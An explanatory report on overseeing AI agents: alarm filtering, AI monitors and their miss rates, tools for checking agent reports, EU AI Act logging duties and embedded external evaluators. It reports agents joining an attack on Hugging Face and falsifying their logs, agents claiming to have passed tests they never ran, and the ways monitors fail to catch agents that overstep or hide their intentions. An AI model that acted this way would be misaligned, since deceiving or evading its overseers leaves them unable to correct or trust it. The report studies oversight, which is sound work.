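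Ranking alarms can help people correct the monitor. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) describes a method that sends likely false alarms to human reviewers but leaves the monitor's original decisions in force. This avoids silently discarding a real incident, but it gives reviewers more to read.

Grouping similar alarms saves more time when a few causes produce most of them. At the teaching hospital, one combination of blood-thinning drugs accounted for 49.8% of the alerts. A pharmacist could examine that combination once and decide when the warning was useful. But a single decision about the whole group could hide one patient for whom the combination is dangerous.

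People often go further and tell the software to stop raising an alarm in some circumstances. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when the rule was the only one covering a type of attack. An attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths by choosing a suitable filename. Each exclusion may have made sense when somebody added it, but nobody was responsible for checking whether it still did. An expiry date would force such a check, though it would also bring back some unwanted alarms.

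A fixed budget limits how many alarms each person handles. In earlier research on controlling untrusted AI, Greenblatt and others allowed people to audit 2% of runs. For a large company with 10 million runs, that would be 200,000 audits, so it would need to audit a much smaller share. If the software discards alarms over the limit, an unusually bad day may look like an ordinary one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that when reviewers have too much to do, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This is safer, but the company gives up some of the speed it uses agents for.

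### A second assistant that investigates first

A second assistant could investigate each alarm before a person sees it. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,247 security alerts, 225 of which came from a simulated attack. Each assistant started with one alert and searched the surrounding logs before dismissing the alert or passing it to an analyst. Each of five common designs missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

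Even an honest assistant can easily misjudge an alert. The assistants often dismissed alerts because their searches had returned nothing, although they may only have searched in the wrong place. Asking them to review their own decisions made things worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions but reversed 79 right ones.

Tsegai and colleagues then gave the work to separate agents. One planned the investigation and proposed a decision, another ran the searches, a third challenged the decision, and a fourth judged the dispute and required stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the other designs sent 8.5% to 14.0%. However, two rules about web-server errors had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have caught 98% of the attack alerts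 by passing on every alert from those two rules, so the test is weak evidence of how the system would handle more varied incidents.

A second filter that checks only the first one's alarms can discard true alarms but can't recover cases the first one missed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for this loss. The first stage of its classifier wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A second stage that reasoned about the flagged actions cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. These miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The assistant in the Hugging Face investigation made a similar mistake when it accepted the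 attackers' approval of one another.

Giving the second assistant more information can also produce more false alarms. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), AI overseers missed 1.4% of errors without a detailed record of how another AI had done its work, and none with it. But the record also increased the share of correct work they wrongly flagged from 39% to 60%. When half the work is flawed, the record is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one run in 100,000 is flawed, as in the example, a missed error would have to be about 1.5 million times as harmful.

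Filtering can leave people with very little to review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agents. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no review. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and rejected seven. The coding agents found a safer way to continue in four of those cases, so only three reached a person. Users would probably give three requests more attention than 720, but they would have no reason to look at the 713 actions that the reviewer approved. In a test with invented cases, the reviewer correctly rejected 90.3% of actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that it doesn't protect against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions.

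A company can estimate how much its filters miss by reading a random sample of what they dismissed, as with a sweep. It can also plant a realistic incident in an agent's own run, which tests coverage, detection and response together. If OpenAI had run a drill in June that copied the network scan, it might have learned that its on-call staff would let the run continue.

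## Interfaces that let people check and dispute an explanation

An overseer who receives an alarm or a report has to decide whether to believe it. This is easier if the explanation is grounded, meaning each claim links to the record that supports it. The explanation is contestable if the overseer can also challenge a claim, rerun the work behind it or get it corrected.

Research on contestable AI mostly concerns people affected by an automated decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving these people information they can use to demand that someone revoke the decision. Evidence that an error is seriously possible is enough to trigger a review but not to overturn the decision.

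An explanation can be useful without helping anyone contest a decision. Suppose an agent suspends a shop's account and explains that it suspends every shop with more than 50 refunds a week. The owner now knows how to avoid another suspension, but to contest this one, they need the list of refunds, which might show that 20 of them belonged to a different shop. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly distinguishes contesting a decision that seems wrong from seeking "recourse" against one that seems correct. People interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) said that those affected can also contest decisions together. For example, if forty suspended owners compare their cases, they may find a fault in the system that each had taken for an isolated mistake.

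### Real citations that don't support their claims

If a report cites an agent's message as evidence that the tests passed, the message proves only that the agent wrote it. A cited message can also be out of date. An agent may announce at step 40 that it will delete a folder, then decide against it at step 60. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a display that groups an agent's behaviour by task and shows each piece of evidence with its position in the run, so a reader would see both steps together.

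AI search tools sometimes invent sources and sometimes misuse real ones. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3% to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. It also cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), an audit of four search engines, found that the answers that seemed most helpful often had the least accurate citations. Engines that copied closely from web pages cited them more accurately, but people found their answers less useful.

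Software can rule out invented citations to a transcript by checking that the quoted words appear in it. Deciding whether those words support the claim takes judgement, but software can help. The method in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) breaks the user's goal into separate requirements and flags mismatches between an agent's behaviour and the evidence in its trace. If one requirement was to run every test and the trace contains no test command, a reader can see that the command is missing without searching for it.

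### Whether people open the evidence

Most people don't check citations when they can. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) studied a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. They clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with a Google AI summary. They ended their browsing session after 26% of these visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without a summary.

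Someone looking up a recipe has little reason to check, so this is weak evidence about overseers. But people check little even when checking is their task. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but pointed at only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. They mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. In *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), people clicked on an average of 0.48 sources when a question matched their existing views, compared with about four when using a traditional search engine. An overseer who hopes that a project is going well may be similarly quick to accept a favourable report.

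More detailed evidence doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that splits an AI's answer into single claims and matches them to claims in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and also shows what the answer left out, which ordinary citations can't do. Twenty-six NASA researchers edited one AI-written draft with the tool and another with ordinary citations. They trusted the AI less with the tool (3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22) but kept about as much of its text (0.75, compared with 0.73, on a scale where 1 means no edits). They also found the tool harder to use. The score measures only how much they edited, so it doesn't show whether they corrected more errors. They had about 20 minutes per draft, and an overseer with a queue of reports may be just as rushed.

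One way to make an agent's work easier to check is to show people only the evidence they need. *HANSEL* (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run were needed to verify the answer. Its tool extracts the pages from those steps and highlights the evidence. This could save most of the reading, but a model chooses the evidence, so a person who reads only the highlights won't see anything the model left out.

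### Layers and branches instead of a long log

DiLLS is a tool for developers whose agents have failed at a task. It first shows a table of the plans the agents tried, with a warning icon where each plan got stuck. Clicking on a step shows what each agent did to complete it, and another click opens the raw log. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested DiLLS with 12 developers, who each spent 20 minutes on one failed run with DiLLS and 20 minutes on another with a chronological log. The developers reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log, and their confidence in their findings was 4.50 out of 5 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log.

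The study had no answer key, so some of the extra failures may not have been real. The developers did agree more when they used DiLLS. With it, 58% of the failures reported for a run were found by all three people who examined that run, compared with 20% with the log. They may have agreed more because they were right more often, or because the same summary had pointed them all to the same places.

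Some of the summary comes from the agents' assessments of their own progress, which can make it too favourable even if the agents are honest. One developer noticed that the agents had recorded progress under a new plan although they had only found the same web address as before. She opened the details and concluded that the agents weren't considering everything they had learned under earlier plans. She could dispute the summary only because the interface let her open the evidence with a click.

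Atlas is an interface for researchers who leave an agent to work for hours and then have many results to review. It replaces the log with a tree whose root is the research goal. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out, and why it ruled any out. Each result links to the decisions behind it, and the researcher can rearrange the results as a table, a timeline or a graph. In a test reported in *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 14 researchers reviewed two runs on their own questions, one with the interface and one in a workspace with a chat window and a document viewer. They rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas.

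The ordinary workspace also listed the rejected directions, but people had trouble finding them in the text, so Atlas helped by arranging information better rather than by adding any. The study measured only opinions, however, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that Atlas helps people verify results more accurately. The best evidence that it does is an anecdote from a week-long trial with six of the researchers. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

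Better displays might also lead people to delegate more. All 12 researchers whom Suh and colleagues interviewed before building Atlas said they gave agents more work when they could see that the agents' decisions were sensible. One followed the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when the agent set out the options and its reasons. That is fine if the reasons are good, but a display that makes weak reasons look orderly could also lead people to delegate more.

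### Comparing runs and changing them

InconLens, the tool from Yan and colleagues, lines up several runs of the same task by milestone, such as finding a share price. A diagram shows the runs as bands flowing from one milestone to the next, in green where they succeeded, red where they failed and orange where they failed and then recovered. The user can click a band to compare what the agents did there, then open the logs.

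In a case study, a developer used InconLens to examine five failed attempts by agents to rebalance an investment portfolio. Some runs had stalled without an error message while looking up prices. The agents kept returning to the same websites until a CAPTCHA blocked them. Other runs got further because the agents wrote a program to fetch the prices. The developer suggested that agents should change strategy sooner when they keep revisiting the same sites. This diagnosis is useful, but the developer had helped to design InconLens, and nobody tested the suggested fix. Five other developers then worked through the same case and liked InconLens, but they had no other tool to compare it with. InconLens also relies on a language model to judge whether each run reached each milestone, and those judgments can be wrong.

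AGDebugger lets people test a suspected cause directly by editing a message that one agent sent to another, returning the agents to that point and letting them continue. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) first asked six people to find the errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version that couldn't rewind for the other. Five preferred AGDebugger, but participants described the errors equally well with both. Eight more people then received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer a run to the right answer. Two succeeded, one after telling the agents to sort a table of baseball statistics before reading from it.

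Participants often couldn't tell whether a change in the agents' behaviour was due to their edit or to chance. If a team of agents gets a task right 20% of the time by luck, someone who tries five useless edits has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success. The team in this study had consistently failed these tasks, so the two successes are stronger evidence that the edits helped, but a developer would still want to reproduce them. AGDebugger also can't take back an email that an agent has already sent.

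### From five agents to a thousand

None of these studies measured how long people took to reach a correct diagnosis. DiLLS came closest by counting the failures people reported in a fixed time.

| Tool | What each person examined | Evidence that the diagnosis was right |
|---|---|---|
| DiLLS | Two failed runs by five agents | None, though people agreed more often |
| Atlas | Two research runs of about 84 minutes, mostly by a single agent | None, only ratings |
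| InconLens | Five runs of one task by five agents | None, only ratings and interviews |
| AGDebugger | One or two failed runs by five agents | Equally good error descriptions, and two of eight people got a right answer |

The longer of the two logs in the AGDebugger study had 90 messages and 7,230 words, which a person can read in half an hour. The illustrative system of 1,300 agents produces more than 250,000 times as much text. An average run in Atlas had about 16 turns and 28 postponed or rejected options, so 1,300 trees of that size would contain roughly 37,000 of them. Suh and colleagues also point out that a decision may emerge from an exchange among several agents, in which case it doesn't belong to any single step of a tree.

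DiLLS and InconLens are also limited because they rely on a central agent that assigns all the work. They use its messages as a summary of what the other agents are doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had organisers but no such central agent.

These tools could still help after another method has narrowed 1,300 runs to twenty. *Insights Generator* (2026), which works on whole collections of traces, instructs an AI investigator to mark each hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive, estimate how common the pattern is, and attach at least eight quotations, each with the run it came from. An overseer could then open those runs in a layered view, much as Docent links its summaries to transcripts.

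### Disputing a count

Suppose an assistant reports that 60 of the 1,300 agents claimed to have passed tests they hadn't run. The overseer clicks the number and sees 60 rows, each with an agent's claim beside the operating system's list of programs that the agent started. They open five rows and find no test program in any of the lists, so those five rows support the assistant's report.

The overseer then asks for the strongest evidence against the count. The assistant replies that in 24 of the 60 cases, a teammate ran the same tests on another machine. The rule had been to count every agent that didn't run the tests itself. The overseer changes the rule to accept tests run by a teammate, and the count falls to 36.

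Before accepting the new number, the overseer opens several of the 24 cases and notices that some teammates ran the tests before the last change to the code, so their results were out of date. The overseer adds a rule that tests must follow the last change, which restores ten cases and brings the number to 46. The contrary evidence prompted a review of 24 cases but overturned only 14. The interface lists those 14 and uses the corrected rules in the next report.

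This takes perhaps half an hour, and each recount takes seconds because the records already contain the times and machine names. It deals well with the objections that assistants make unsupported claims and that checking those claims takes too much effort, provided the overseer actually clicks.

The 60 rows don't include any false claims that the assistant missed, and the overseer had to think to ask about tests. Atlas helps a little by showing people rejected options they didn't ask about, but it can show only choices that the agent recorded. One researcher discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000. If the agent never described this as a choice, the tree would have no branch for it. The dispute over the tests would also have ended early without the operating system's list, because the overseer would have had only the agents' claims.

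An assistant asked for evidence against its own explanation may overlook the same facts again or, if it is dishonest, offer a weak objection that the overseer will easily dismiss. Giving the request and the original records to a different assistant is safer.

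## Whether record-keeping laws produce understanding

An overseer can use an independent record to dispute a count only if somebody has kept that record. Companies have mostly decided for themselves what to log. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, will require some of them to keep logs, which would help ensure that the events that matter are recorded.

### What the AI Act will require

The Act's logging rules cover "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices and lifts. *Article 12*, the main rule, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed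 substantially, and monitor it both after it goes on sale and in daily use.

The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must keep any logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (activemind.legal, *Article 19*). Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system (aai-institute, *Record-Keeping*). Six months may be too short, because the EU's AI Office can fine a company over a system it supervises up to five years after an infringement, and by then the company may have lawfully deleted the log.

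These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Hiring systems fall under the earlier date, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. Systems on the market before the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and providers can keep selling new copies of them. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore run for years without any duty to log. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

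The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, mostly of an unreleased model, so these logging duties probably would not have applied.

Article 12 leaves most of a log's contents open. It sets a minimum list of events only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two technical standards should give other providers more detail, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither was final in June 2026. The European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May and covers events that may reveal hazards or substantial modifications. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. An older listing,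 iTeh's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, forecasts its European publication for June 2027, which would give providers of hiring systems less than six months to apply it.

Other rules require companies to report incidents. Under Article 73 of the Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 55 puts a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A 2025 California law gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours. But companies can report only what they have noticed. OpenAI first found evidence of its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in a week after it ended.

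### Sixty applicants who had been ill

Suppose a warehouse company buys a hiring system of four agents. The first condenses each application into a standard form, the second compares the form with the job's requirements, the third ranks the applicants, and the fourth writes the rejection letters. A manager approves the rejections in batches. Of 400 applicants, 60 have had a long illness that kept them off work. The system rejects 54 of these (90%) and 170 of the other 340 (50%). Nobody yet knows that the first agent's form has no space to explain a gap in employment, so the agent writes "not working", which the second agent counts as a lack of recent experience.

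Systems usually log inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*. A log like that would settle some of an investigator's questions:

| Question | Would the log answer it? |
|---|---|
| When did the system run, and on which version? | Yes |
| Whom did it reject? | Yes |
| Did the manager approve the rejections? | Probably, but not whether the manager read the applications |
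| Did people who had been ill do worse? | Only in combination with health data |
| Which agent caused the difference? | Only if the log includes what the agents passed to one another |
| Would these people have done better without the gap? | No, someone has to run the system again |
| Did anyone at either company know? | No, the answer would be in emails and interviews |

The paper argues that such logs fall short of Article 12 because many serious failures come from how people and AI delegate and supervise work. The argument is persuasive here, since a log of the forms would have contained the words "not working". But even a complete log wouldn't prove that the gap mattered. To show that, investigators would have to remove the gaps from the 60 applications and run the same version of the system again. If the system then rejected about 30 of them, the gaps would explain the difference.

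Investigators also need to know who had been ill. The 2026 amendments let companies use health data to look for bias where strictly necessary, but require them to delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A later investigator might therefore be unable to repeat the comparison.

An honest analysis assistant could use the usual log to list the rejected applicants within minutes, but it could only guess why applicants with gaps in their histories did badly.

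Public bodies will have better access to the log than applicants will. A national equality body can request it through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. If necessary, that regulator has to get the log from the provider or deployer. Article 86 entitles a rejected applicant to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but not to the log.

### What investigators did without the recording

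On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 soon after take-off. The cockpit voice recorder kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Boeing couldn't find any record of its factory opening and closing the panel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) still found that four bolts were missing. It examined the panel for the damage that bolts would have caused and obtained a photograph texted between members of a Boeing team.

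The NTSB could do this because it has legal power to demand evidence and engineers who know how to interpret it. International rules also require the country leading an accident investigation to publish a final report, meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame. The Federal Aviation Administration, not the NTSB, can ground aircraft, and it grounded about 171 similar planes the day after the accident.

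For the hiring system, the AI Act provides for storing records, gives regulators access to them, and lets regulators order corrections. It doesn't create a body like the NTSB that has the skill to work out what happened and a duty to publish its findings. The AI Office must publish its decisions in the cases it handles, but a decision that a company broke a rule doesn't have to explain how the harm happened.

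Agent logs are also harder to interpret than flight data. A flight recorder records quantities such as speed and altitude, and engineers know how these affect an aircraft. Agents write much of their own logs, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of theirs.

### Investigations by invitation

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, METR proposed that companies track such incidents and let independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review those investigations in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data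 for similar behaviour. They might also have a model trained without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. A full investigation could take weeks or months. For its own investigation in August, METR had six days and no access to the main model.

METR's proposal reportedly called on companies rather than lawmakers. After August, one critic online suggested a law requiring companies to submit to investigation when an incident passed a set level of severity, and wanted investigators to have the NTSB's level of access and editorial independence. A threshold would be necessary because 44 full investigations could occupy the few qualified people for years. But companies would have a reason to understate how severe their incidents were, so someone else would have to judge that.

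Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would usually have to withdraw from an audit. A law could stop companies from revoking access and forbid the closest ties, but it wouldn't supply more people who can do the work.

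Outside evaluators also need access early enough to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, wants evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

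### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access". The team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, though bank examiners have legal authority.

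METR will publish its findings, and *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the terms. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, so readers can at least learn when METR objects to one.

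OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and request delays. Each has a limited task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. They will look at training, testing and internal use, and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

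In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The lack of access to messages could matter a great deal, since the photograph of the missing bolts came from a message.

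In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but says the programme falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. The programme still improves on the situation in August in one respect, because assessors will be able to watch a model in training and use while the company can still change it.

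### The case against logging more

A log would have to hold medical details to explain the 54 rejections, and the applicants may not want anyone to keep those details. It might also record how long the manager spent on each application, which is a form of workplace surveillance. Cockpit recordings raise similar concerns. US law forbids the NTSB to release them, and the agency publishes only the relevant parts of a transcript. A similar rule for AI could let investigators read sensitive logs without making them public.

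Companies also have reasons to keep some information secret. Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Showing this information only to evaluators addresses much of the concern, but the public then has to trust the evaluators.

Storing a log is cheap, but protecting it and paying people to interpret it cost much more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate AI. It adds that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. The maker of a small hiring system has far less to spend, and the EU cited unexpectedly heavy compliance burdens as a reason for amending the AI Act.

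Companies may also comply for show. A provider could log thousands of routine events and leave out the one form that explains the rejections. Access can also be for show if the people who have it can't use it. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a related view from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

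A regulator could test whether a log is useful by planting a fault in a copy of the hiring system and asking an outside investigator to find it from the log. If the investigator can't, the provider is probably logging the wrong events. The draft European standard already has a section on continually reassessing which events to log, and providers could base those reassessments on the test results.
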